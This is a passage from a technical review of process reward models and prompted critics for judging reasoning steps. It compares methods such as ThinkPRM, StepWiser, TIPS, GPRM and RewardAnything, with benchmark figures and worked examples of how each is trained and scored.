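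The small PRM with code slightly beats the much larger prompted critic on the two familiar datasets. On the unfamiliar ones, it loses by four points on CRT and is level on SciTab. The prompted critic also does worse on the unfamiliar datasets, so harder material accounts for much of the PRM's drop. Compared with their averages on the familiar datasets, the PRM falls 13 points on CRT and the prompted critic falls 8, while on SciTab they fall 6 and 5. CRT keeps the Wikipedia tables but asks harder questions, while SciTab changes the subject, so in this small test the PRM's training generalized less well to harder questions than to a new subject.

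The code seems to matter more than the training. Without it, even the trained 32-billion-parameter model does worse than the prompted critic on all four datasets. Removing the code puts the trained model at some disadvantage, since it learned to rely on it, but the prompted critic had no Python interpreter either. In a sample of 60 steps where running code had changed the PRM's verdict, the change was right in 43, mostly because the program counted or compared numbers reliably. QwQ-32B also wrote the explanations that the PRMs trained on, so this again compares a trained model with the model that produced its training data.

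Good step judgements didn't always lead to good answers. Tang and colleagues used the scorers to pick one of eight solutions. On CRT, the small PRM with code picked the right answer 53.3% of the time and the prompted critic 55.5%, both below the 56.5% for a majority vote. The prompted critic did beat the vote on SciTab.

The researchers blame the loose connections between steps in this kind of problem. One solution counts the drivers in each racing team and lists five teams with at least three drivers, but then answers 4. Seven of its eight steps are fine, so even if every step were scored correctly, the average would be 0.875. Another solution reads figures from the wrong opinion polls but still reaches the right conclusion about which lead was larger. Averaging is part of the problem, and in mathematics too it hides a single error that makes the answer wrong. Using the lowest step score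 instead would have rejected the racing solution, but it would also have rejected the polling solution.

### Solutions by other models

A PRM's performance may also depend on who wrote the solutions it learned from. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo labels increase this dependence, because they reflect both the quality of each step and the strengths of the model that finished the solutions.

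This would help explain Math-Shepherd's score of 31.5 on solutions from twelve unfamiliar models, but its effect on that score can't be separated from the effects of other faults in Monte Carlo labels. Two more PRMs in ProcessBench were trained by roughly the same method on solutions from different models. They scored 28.4 and 26.6, so changing the source of the training solutions didn't fix the problem.

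PRMs seem to handle solutions from unfamiliar models better when they are trained on human labels. A model in the GPT-4 family wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while Qwen and Llama models wrote those in ProcessBench. On ProcessBench's MATH problems, which are similar to the training problems, the PRM trained on PRM800K scored 62.6 and Math-Shepherd's scored 29.5. The first PRM has no comparable score on GPT-4's own solutions, so it is unknown how much its score dropped because different models wrote the solutions.

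*VersaPRM* reports a small test in which its PRM, trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, weighted the votes of DeepSeek-R1, a large and much stronger reasoning model from January 2025, on about 145 law questions. With 16 solutions per question, this weighting did slightly better than a plain majority vote and also beat weighting with the mathematics PRM. The researchers call the finding preliminary, and they tested only law because of the cost.

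## Does a little training improve a prompted critic?

A little training usually raises a prompted critic's scores, although some of the gain comes from teaching it to finish its check and state a verdict. The clearest experiment is ThinkPRM. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (April 2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues tested four reasoning models as prompted critics, then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples to make a generative PRM. From two of the four they also trained a discriminative PRM on about 90 times as many step labels. Comparing scorers built from the same model rules out a stronger base as the reason one beats another.

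Three of the four models are Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The fourth is QwQ-32B-Preview.

### How the prompted critics failed

Khalifa and colleagues tested the critics on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Changing a few words of the instruction sometimes moved F1 by 3 to 4 points. Changing the kind of question mattered far more. On OlympiadBench, QwQ scored 50.6 when the prompt asked for comments on the steps and then one yes-or-no verdict. It scored 65.4 when the prompt told it to look for the first wrong step before giving that verdict, and 40.1 when it had to label every step. (These F1 scores appear to measure only whether the critic accepts or rejects the whole solution. That is easier than naming the first wrong step, so the scores can't be set beside standard ProcessBench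 results.)

Many outputs contained no usable verdict. The 14-billion-parameter model gave none for 13.3% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 18.6% of the Omni-MATH ones. Sometimes it solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and gave its answer in the wrong format. Other times it repeated itself or was still reasoning when it reached the token limit. Its correct verdicts mostly came from checks of under 3,000 tokens, while the failures peaked at 7,000 to 8,000.

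One printed failure concerns the value of 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/…))). The model correctly identifies that step 6 of the solution multiplies out an equation incorrectly, and its own algebra gives the right value, √2. It then runs a numerical check, wrongly gets about 2.414, and gets stuck trying to reconcile the two numbers, never giving a verdict on the error it found.

### A thousand filtered checks

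The researchers created the training data by prompting a critic, QwQ, to check solutions from PRM800K and label each step correct or incorrect. They kept a check only if its labels were readable, every label matched the human one, and the text was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, about half of them on incorrect solutions. These checks contain roughly 8,000 step labels, while the discriminative model used for comparison trained on all 712,000 in the PRM800K training set.

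They deleted any text after the last label, then fine-tuned each model to reproduce the checks word by word. On a single A100 chip, this took an hour and a half for the 14-billion-parameter model and four and a half hours for QwQ. Both runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Nobody had to write critiques, because the human labels were used only to filter the checks. The filter doesn't test whether a check's reasons are sound, and the paper concedes that some bad checks may have got through. About 92% of the labels are "correct", so a check that approved every step without examining it would have passed on a solution without errors.

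The step labels were still useful. When the researchers filtered only by whether a check's last label agreed with the final answer, they kept almost twice as many checks (128,000 against 65,000), but the resulting PRM was clearly worse at guiding a search.

### Better judgement or better-formed answers?

The table shows the results on OlympiadBench before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns give the percentage of outputs without a usable verdict.

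| Base model | F1, prompted | F1, fine-tuned | No verdict, prompted | No verdict, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4 | 1.4 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9 | 15.1 |

A rough calculation can separate the gain from better judgement from the gain from finishing more checks. It assumes that a missing verdict counts as a wrong one, and that missing verdicts are equally common for flawed and correct solutions. Dividing the F1 by the share of usable outputs then estimates how well the model did when it gave a verdict. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this is 72.8 / 0.867 = 84 before training and 87.3 / 0.977 = 89 after. On that estimate, only about 5 of the 14.5 points came from better judgement, and the rest came from finishing more checks. For the 7-billion-parameter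 model, the same calculation gives 55 before and 74 after, so most of its gain came from better judgement.

The smallest model's prompted score of 5.0 is well below the 39.1 the paper gives for random guessing. Missing verdicts don't explain the gap, since correcting for them only raises the score to about 10. The model may have given almost every solution the same verdict, which would make its F1 very low.

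QwQ gained 22.5 points even though it failed to give a verdict more often after training, so the gain can't come from better formatting. The researchers found QwQ hard to train with LoRA and expect that training all of its parameters would fix this. Much of the gain was available without training, since the untrained QwQ had already reached 65.4 with the prompt that told it to look for the first wrong step. The measured benefit of training therefore ranges from about 8 to 33 points, depending on which of the three prompts is the baseline.

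That better prompt also raised the 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning to 77.7, with 17% of its verdicts missing. Correcting for the missing verdicts gives about 94, higher than the fine-tuned model's 89. This correction probably overstates the prompted model's performance, because the model is likely to fail to give a verdict on the solutions that are hardest to judge. Still, the result suggests that a capable reasoning model already has most of the ability it needs to judge solutions, and fine-tuning mainly makes it give verdicts more reliably.

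### Choosing answers, in mathematics and elsewhere

In best-of-N, ThinkPRM-14B matched or beat the discriminative PRM from the same base on 100 problems from MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME competition. In guided search on the same 100 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of both steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small general model from 2024, and ThinkPRM led by about 5 points, or five problems. Averaging the scores from four separate ThinkPRM checks added more than 5 points.

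The tests outside mathematics are more interesting because both PRMs had trained only on mathematics. On 86 doctoral-level physics questions, ThinkPRM scored 8 percentage points higher than the discriminative PRM when each chose from 32 solutions. On 200 programming problems, it scored 4.5 points higher. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's much more heavily trained discriminative PRM, also did poorly on the programming problems. ThinkPRM's leads amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems, so their exact size is uncertain.

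Khalifa and colleagues see this as evidence that discriminative PRMs are fragile in new subjects. Besides the written check, the amount of training may also matter. When they fine-tuned ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, it improved on MATH-500 but got somewhat worse outside mathematics. A thousand examples may be enough to teach the form of a check without displacing what the model has already learned about physics or code.

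### Overconfidence and early verdicts

After ThinkPRM writes its check, it is asked whether the solution is correct, and its score is the probability that it answers "yes". These scores cluster near 0 and 1, as they do for a prompted critic that writes before it scores. They are therefore a poor way to rank two solutions that the model accepts.

Once ThinkPRM has called a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to call the following steps incorrect too, whether or not they are. The training data may contribute to this bias. QwQ was prompted to stop at the first wrong step, so ThinkPRM would have been trained on few examples of correct steps that follow an incorrect one. The bias does little harm when the task is to find the first error, but it makes the later labels less reliable. Written checks also take far more compute than a single pass through a discriminative PRM.

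### Later methods

Later methods keep the written check but change the labels, the training or the text that the model reads. *GenPRM* (2025) adds checks by running code. R-PRM (She and colleagues, 2025) adds preference training. StepWiser (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning on Monte Carlo labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, which uses no step labels. GPRM (Zhang and colleagues) lets the model read the rest of the solution before it judges a step.

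The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench for identifying the first wrong step. The scores come from three papers and the base models differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Generative PRM | How it was trained | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM-14B (2025) | Fine-tuning on 1,000 checks | 59.1 |
| StepWiser, 7B (2025) | Reinforcement learning on Monte Carlo labels | 61.9 |
| R-PRM-7B (2025) | Fine-tuning, then preference training | 70.4 |
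| GenPRM-7B (2025) | Fine-tuning on checks with code | 74.3 |
| GPRM-4B (2026) | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on step labels | 74.3 |
| TIPS, 4B (2026) | Reinforcement learning on final-answer labels | 85.2 |

ThinkPRM's 59.1 comes from Fan and colleagues. ThinkPRM scored 53.9 on OlympiadBench and 52.9 on Omni-MATH. The ThinkPRM paper reports 87.3 and 85.7 on the same benchmarks, but for judging whole solutions. Identifying the wrong step is evidently much harder than detecting that a solution contains one. The 59.1 is only slightly higher than the 56.5 of the 7-billion-parameter discriminative PRM trained on human labels.

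GenPRM was trained on checks written by a reasoning model of about 32 billion parameters and filtered against Monte Carlo estimates. GenPRM-7B scored almost the same on GSM8K (73.7) as on Omni-MATH (73.8), whereas most scorers do much worse on Omni-MATH, the harder set. On average, though, writing and running code gave GenPRM little advantage over the best discriminative PRMs. GenPRM-7B averaged less than a point above Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and GenPRM-32B averaged 77.6, less than a point below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The paper lists the extra computation and the focus on mathematics as limitations.

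R-PRM scored 65.2 after fine-tuning and 70.4 after direct preference optimisation. The second stage mostly made it stricter. On OlympiadBench, it found 60.2% of the errors, up from 48.6%, but passed only 67.8% of the correct solutions, down from 77.3%.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Fine-tuning on fixed examples teaches a critic to imitate good checks. StepWiser's critic writes its own, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the step label. Xiong and colleagues took the labels from 16 continuations per step but changed the usual rule, under which a single success makes a step correct. One of their rules compares the success rate after the step with the rate before it:

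a step counts as correct if (success rate after) / (success rate before) > γ

They set γ to 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations from step 1 solve the cosine problem, but only 4 of 16 do after the false identity, by repairing the missing minus sign. The usual rule accepts the false step, but the ratio rule rejects it because 4/12 is well below 0.7.

StepWiser scored 53.8 with the usual rule, 60.5 with the ratio and 61.9 with a related rule that adds credit for progress. A discriminative PRM trained from the same base model on the same labels as the best version scored 39.7.

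These experiments also help separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out a check. With the ratio labels, an ordinary discriminative PRM scored 35.7. Reinforcement learning without a written check raised this to 47.9, and adding the written check raised it to 60.5, so each contributed about 12 points. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning contributed about 10 points and the written check only 2, so the benefit of a written check seems to be limited by the model's own reasoning ability.

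The training data also needed roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. When the researchers kept the natural imbalance, the 7-billion-parameter judge learned to approve most steps and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

One result in StepWiser seems to contradict ThinkPRM. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model on filtered checks, the same kind of training that ThinkPRM received, gave a score of 23.1, slightly below the discriminative PRM's 24.1. The base model probably explains much of the difference. ThinkPRM started from models that already reasoned at length and trained them on checks written by a 32-billion-parameter one, while StepWiser started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models. ThinkPRM also used labels from people, whereas StepWiser used Monte Carlo estimates.

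StepWiser needed much more than light training. Labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 chips, and reinforcement learning took another five days. The total was around 3,600 chip-hours, about 800 times what QwQ's fine-tuning needed.

### Learning to check steps from final answers

TIPS, from September 2026, uses much less supervision. The model reads a solution, writes a check of it, labels every step and then says whether the final answer is right. Its reward is 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, so the reward doesn't depend on the step labels.

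The model writes several checks of each solution, and training compares their rewards. Suppose it writes eight checks of the cosine solution and correctly concludes in five of them that the solution's answer is wrong. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625. Each of the five successful checks gets an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, and each of the others gets −0.625. Training makes every token of the successful checks more likely, including the step labels, and every token of the others less likely. If checks that find the false identity reach the right verdict more often, the model learns to find such errors.

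Fan and colleagues support this with a result from information theory. Let Z be the written check, Y the true step labels, D whether the solution is really right, and R the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. With P_e as the rate of wrong final verdicts,

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the check contains about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check, H_b(P_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that remains once the true step labels are known. If the outcome starts out as uncertain as a coin toss (1 bit), the final verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 bits, the check must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps.

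However, the right side can never exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is either yes or no. Knowing that a solution contains an error somewhere could provide that 1 bit. Identifying the first wrong step among nine can take over 3 bits, so the theorem doesn't explain why TIPS gets better at locating errors, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

The researchers trained prompted critics on 3,200 solutions from the dataset that Ding and colleagues built from the MATH training problems, using only the final-answer labels. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general model from 2025, rose from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench. The reasoning version of the same model rose from 60.3 to 85.2. An implicit PRM trained on the same 3,200 labels scored 26.7, and one trained on 197,000 scored 41.5. The general model's improvement depended on writing out its check, because when it had to print the labels directly,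 it started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points.

TIPS does more than compare final answers. Its reasoning version scored an F1 of 80.0 on Omni-MATH, while a critic that passed every flawed solution with a right answer, and made no other mistake, would score 79.4.

The training also didn't make the models much better at mathematics. The reasoning model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition rose from 80.0% to 80.8%. A larger model in the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, solved more problems (86.7%) but scored 80.3 as a prompted critic, about 5 points below the trained 4-billion-parameter model.

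As with ThinkPRM, some of the improvement may come from the form of the output. Before training, the reasoning model did worst on the easiest problems, with 52.1 on GSM8K and 70.1 on MATH, which doesn't look like a lack of skill. It was also already good at choosing among eight solutions, picking correctly 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

Fan and colleagues also tested two proprietary models from 2026 as prompted critics. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3, both below o1-mini's 87.9, even though o1-mini dates from 2024. The gap may partly reflect how much each model reasoned, since o1-mini always reasons at length. TIPS also scored below o1-mini.

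The method can fail when the base model is weak at checking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 2024, quickly got better at predicting whether an answer was right, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It may have learned to tell that a solution was wrong without learning to find the error. This helps reconcile TIPS with StepWiser's finding that step labels are much better than final-answer labels. StepWiser based that comparison on RL-TANGO, which used the same Qwen2.5 base model and scored 43.9.

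Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked the general model's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error in 47 of them and also explained it correctly in 38 (63% of the 60). Even here, about a fifth of the correctly located errors came with an incorrect explanation.

The gains were smaller for agents that use tools. Training on 2,905 records of agents at work improved three models by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding an agent's first bad step. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or because it searched in the wrong place, so knowing that it failed reveals less about which step was wrong.

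### Reading the rest of the solution

GPRM judges each step after reading the earlier steps with the verdicts it gave them, the step itself, and all the later steps. The other methods mostly judge a step from what comes before it. Later steps matter because an apparent detour may turn out to be useful, and a reasoning model may deliberately try something and then correct it. GPRM writes about whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps support it, whether it helps solve the problem, and whether it is correct in itself.

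To train GPRM, Zhang and colleagues started with 80,000 solutions and had Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger model, insert errors and write the analyses. They then used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard examples from PRM800K, with a reward for each correct step verdict. PRM800K's solutions stop at the first error, so the larger model wrote the missing endings, and they kept only those that reached a wrong answer. This could teach GPRM to reject a step because of how the solution ends, but the ending is a poor guide when a later step repairs the mistake.

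Training the 4-billion-parameter version took 20 hours on eight A100 chips. It scored 72.3 after fine-tuning and 74.3 after reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8. The paper's claimed 5.4-point lead over strong baselines is its lead over R-PRM, and its lead over GenPRM-7B is only 1.5 points. TIPS reached 77.7 with far less data, starting from a similar general model of the same size.

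GPRM does seem to benefit from seeing the later steps. Without them, the fine-tuned version's score fell from 72.3 to 56.3, and without the earlier verdicts it fell to 61.1. Removing both gave 57.0, about the same as removing the later steps alone, so the earlier verdicts helped only when the later steps were present. Feeding verdicts forward also carries the risk seen in ThinkPRM, since one early mistake is fed into every later judgement. In guided search the later steps don't exist yet, so the system has to complete every candidate before GPRM can score it.

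GPRM also did well at finding agents' errors without training on agents. The test covers household tasks in a text-based world, online shopping and general research questions. The 4-billion-parameter version found the earliest critical error in 47% of cases and the 14-billion-parameter version in 54%. GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, found it in 28% with a direct prompt and 45% inside AgentDebug, a system built for this task. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents complete more tasks when GPRM checks their steps.

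## Can the standard of judgement be changed without retraining?

Rewriting a prompted critic's instructions gives it a new standard immediately, while a discriminative PRM needs new labels and another training run. The standard so far has nearly always been correctness, but a teacher may also want to penalise skipped explanations, and a developer who pays for every token may want to penalise unnecessary steps. An instruction such as "penalise unnecessary steps" is a principle, meaning a standard of judgement stated in ordinary language. A principle takes a minute to write, but getting a critic to apply it is harder, and several studies have found critics judging in their usual way instead.

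### Where the standard sits

Write x for the problem, s₁, …, s_n for the steps of the solution and p for the principle. The two kinds of scorer then compute

PRM: r_t = r_θ(x, s₁, …, s_t)

Critic: r_t = r_φ(x, s₁, …, s_n, p)

where θ and φ are the parameters of the two models. The PRM has no p. Its standard is part of θ, and the step labels put it there during training. The critic's φ comes from general training, and p can change from one call to the next.

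Two PRMs can therefore have the same design but apply different standards. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes labels that mark whether the step itself is correct. A user could type a principle above the problem, but an ordinary PRM hasn't been trained to score steps by it.

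The one partial exception is the "neutral" label in PRM800K, which let Lightman and colleagues change how doubtful steps counted without retraining, but only in a way the labels' designers had foreseen.

### One change, worked through both

Suppose the standard for a step changes from "correct" to "correct and needed". Let c_t be 1 if step t is correct, and let n_t be 1 if the solution would be incomplete without it. The old label is c_t and the new one is c_t × n_t.

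A correct solution to the cosine problem might include one extra step. Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Step 2 confirms the subtraction by adding 360 back to 208 to get 568. Step 3 uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to reach 152. The old labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and the new ones are 1, 1, 0, 1.

Retraining the PRM requires rechecking every step labeled 1. Steps labeled 0 keep their label, because a wrong step fails both standards. Monte Carlo estimation can't supply the new labels, because a completer that continues from the superfluous step 2 is about as likely to reach 152 as one that continues from step 1, so the estimate doesn't show that the step was unnecessary. The labels have to come from people or a prompted critic, at the kind of cost described earlier.

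Even good labels may not be enough. A discriminative PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it can learn to reject a step that repeats an earlier one, but it can't determine whether a detour will be useful. For example, calculating sin 208° is essential or pointless depending on what comes later in the solution.

The critic's prompt needs one more sentence, perhaps "Also reject a step if the solution would be complete without it." The critic is also given the whole solution, so it can check whether any later step uses sin 208°.

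After the standard changes, both scorers need a new labelled test set. The useful test cases are correct but unneeded steps, because their verdict should change. A step that is wrong under both standards can't show whether the change worked. The set also needs correct and necessary steps, to check whether the critic has started rejecting everything that looks routine. A few hundred labelled steps are enough for a first check, far fewer than it takes to train a PRM. If a critic rejects 80 of 100 unneeded steps, for example, the standard error of its rejection rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

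### Redundant steps in PRMBench

*PRMBENCH*, a benchmark from January 2025, comes close to testing this change. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain one of eight kinds of fault, including redundant steps, circular reasoning, steps that contradict each other and missing conditions. A ninth category contains different correct solutions to the same problem, which a scorer should accept. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes.

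The benchmark's score combines two F1 scores:

PRMScore = w₁ F1_neg + w₂ F1

These are ordinary F1 scores, based on precision and recall, so they can't be compared with those from ProcessBench. F1_neg measures how well the scorer finds faulty steps, and F1 measures how well it identifies sound ones. The published PRMScores are consistent with weighting the two equally. Sound steps are so common that a high F1 is easy to get. In the redundancy category, only about 2 of every 15 steps are faulty, so a scorer that approved everything would have an F1_neg of 0 and an F1 of about 93. Its PRMScore would be about 46, which means that scores near 50 are very poor.

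| Scorer | Redundant steps flagged (%) | Other steps passed (%) | Redundancy score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B (2024), trained | 25.1 | 94.0 | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (2024), trained | 24.2 | 88.8 | 56.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025), trained | 5.4 | 97.4 | 50.4 | 68.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (2024), prompted | 31.4 | 84.3 | 57.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024), prompted | 70.4 | 66.5 | 57.0 | 66.8 |
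| o1-mini (2024), prompted | 41.5 | 90.4 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2024), prompted | 47.1 | 90.9 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

Overall, the best PRM is within a point of the best prompted critics. On redundancy, it is 18 points behind Gemini and only slightly better than a scorer that approves everything. This is to be expected, because the Qwen team used both of its sources of labels to identify errors, and a redundant step isn't an error. People scored 80.2 on a sample of the redundancy cases, far above even the best critics.

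ReasonEval-7B shows that the weakness isn't built into PRMs. Its makers used PRM800K's neutral label to train a separate redundancy score, and it beat every other PRM on redundancy despite a middling overall result. In similar tests that Song and colleagues built for biology, chemistry and physics, it scored between 69 and 75 on redundancy, while the large Qwen PRM scored between 42 and 45. The label doesn't guarantee success, though, because the 34-billion-parameter ReasonEval scored 54.8 on redundancy in mathematics, lower than the 7B model. The researchers suggest training other PRMs on fewer neutral steps, which would avoid relabelling but still require a training run.

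The standard was in the critics' prompt, which had them score each step for validity and redundancy. A redundancy score of +1 meant that the step could be left out. The prompt also included two worked examples. In one of them, "So x=1250" appears twice in the solution, and the second occurrence gets a redundancy score of +1.

This didn't help weaker models much. The seven open models the team prompted averaged 51.0 on redundancy, about the same as the PRMs' 50.5. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter model, flagged 70% of the redundant steps but also 71% of the others. All the critics had the same instructions, so the results don't show how much of the stronger models' lead comes from the sentence about redundancy and how much from general ability. The figures for o1-mini are rough because the team tested it on only 394 cases, of which about 48 would be for redundancy.

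Researchers have to choose what counts as redundant. The PRMBench team showed GPT-4o how to add redundancy with an example in which the solver multiplies two numbers and later multiplies them again to make sure. PRMBench counts the second multiplication as a fault, but other researchers would reward it. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a prompted judge gives each whole answer separate marks for verification (checking the result) and efficiency (avoiding unnecessary dead ends). The best reason to want a standard that can change is that someone who needs a reliable answer and someone who needs a short one could reasonably want opposite verdicts on the same step.

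### From a constitution to a fixed scorer

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, made written principles a well-known way to steer critiques. It dealt with harmful chat replies, not reasoning steps. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request. The developers then show it a principle drawn at random from a short list and prompt it to point out how the reply breaks the principle and to rewrite the reply. After a few rounds, they fine-tune a model on the rewritten replies. The researchers noted that the critiques were sometimes inaccurate or overstated, though the rewritten replies were generally less harmful.

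In the second stage, a model reads a principle and two replies to the same request, then picks the better reply. Its probabilities for the two choices become labels for training a preference model to score replies, and those scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The critiques in this pipeline need only a prompt, so changing a principle changes the next critique. But the finished chatbot and the preference model encode the principles in their parameters, so changing the list means generating new data and retraining both. Like a discriminative PRM, the preference model has a fixed standard once trained, although the principles made its labels cheaper to produce.

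### Training a scorer to accept principles

A trained scorer's standard can still be changed without retraining if principles were part of its input during training. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles for each question, uses them to critique the responses, and then scores the responses. Separate runs can produce different principles, and their scores can be added together.

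This adapts the standard to the question but not to the user. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who care about different things can reasonably rank the same two responses differently. Its model, released in June 2025, lets the user supply the principle for judging responses. Given a principle, a question and a list of responses, the model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses.

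The team wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for testing. Several language models wrote responses for each pair of principle and question. Four large models from late 2024 and 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged the responses. An algorithm searched for the longest ranking in which enough of the judges, for example three of the four, supported every pairwise preference. For the test set, two people also checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted.

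RewardAnything is Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 of these ranked lists. Most of the reward was for agreeing with the judges' ranking, and a small part was for well-formed output. Ranking mistakes lowered the reward more when the difference in quality was large. If the judges' scores for three responses are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the reward more than swapping the last two.

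The table shows how often each scorer ranked a pair of responses correctly under the 50 unseen principles.

| Scorer | Correct pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025), prompted | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything-8B (2025), trained | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), prompted | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), prompted | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025), prompted | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything-8B, trained and run without principles | 67.4 |
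| GPT-4.1 Nano (2025), prompted | 64.3 |

The second-to-last model is the most informative baseline. It was given no principle and still got 67.4% right, because a good response tends to be good under many principles. Scorers should therefore be compared against 67% rather than the 50% expected by chance. Measured this way, access to principles improved RewardAnything's score by about 14 points, while prompted Qwen3-8B did only slightly better than the baseline and GPT-4.1 Nano did worse.

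The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on the same data, without reinforcement learning, lowered accuracy to 62.3%, below that of the untrained Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues think fine-tuning led the model to memorise its examples. The finished model scored 8 points lower when it was not allowed to write out its reasoning.

The test principles were unseen in training, but the test is not fully independent of it. The same four judges ranked the responses for both, so the model may have learned some of their shared preferences as well as how to apply a principle. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which scored well on the test, also helped set the answers they were scored against. All 200 principles come from the same team and the same five categories.

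DeepSeek-GRM and RewardAnything both score whole responses. A principle about tone can apply to a whole response, but "penalise unnecessary steps" is more useful if the scorer identifies which steps are unnecessary.

### Principles for single steps

Some work from 2025 and 2026 applies written standards to individual steps, usually with a prompted judge. In *PRISM* (2026), a critic marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and adds a note of at most 12 words. Under the prompt's rules, the critic gives −1 to any later step that depends on a wrong one, even if the deduction itself is valid. Users could reverse this rule by editing a line of the prompt.

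Other systems use a rubric, or checklist of principles, that varies with the step or the problem. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models for medical reasoning and checks each step only against the items that fit it. For a search, the judge considers how the model acquires evidence. Once the search has returned results, the judge also considers how the model appraises and applies them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) generates a rubric for each reported software bug. An item may specify which files are relevant, what kind of edit to expect or how many steps are reasonable, and each item has its own weight.

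*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) scores each step of an agent's work under principles from a library and then adjusts for the outcome. With r̂ for the share of available points that the step earned and r_o for the outcome (1 if the final answer is right, 0 if not), the step's reward is

r = r̂ + r_o − 1

A step that earns 7 of 10 points gets 0.7 if the final answer is right and −0.3 if it is wrong. Scoring by the principles can still separate good steps from bad ones within a single attempt, but no step in a failed attempt gets a positive reward.

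Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed of these methods in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. Earlier rubric methods added up the items into one score for the whole solution, which treats all its steps alike. To see what this misses, the team had a judge check the steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in those with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

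Their judge therefore decides whether each rubric item applies and, if so, to which step. Some items reward standard good practice, others penalise known mistakes, and bonus items reward extras such as a second way of checking the answer. Each type has a fixed total (0.8, −1.0 and 1.0, respectively), divided equally among its items. Suppose the rubric for the cosine problem has four items for good practice and two for known mistakes. Reducing 568° to 208° might then give step 1 a reward of 0.8/4 = 0.2, and dropping the minus sign would give step 2 a penalty of 1.0/2 = 0.5. For training, the system compares each step's total with the totals for the same step number in other attempts, even though steps with the same number may do quite different things.

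Models trained on these step rewards did better than models trained on whole-solution rubric scores, by an average of 3.57 points over six mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B and 2.75 for Qwen3-32B. But the method required GPT-5 to write a rubric for each of about 16,000 problems by comparing correct and flawed solutions, using an answer key to tell them apart. A general sentence such as "reward a second method" is easy to replace, but a new set of problems needs a new set of rubrics.

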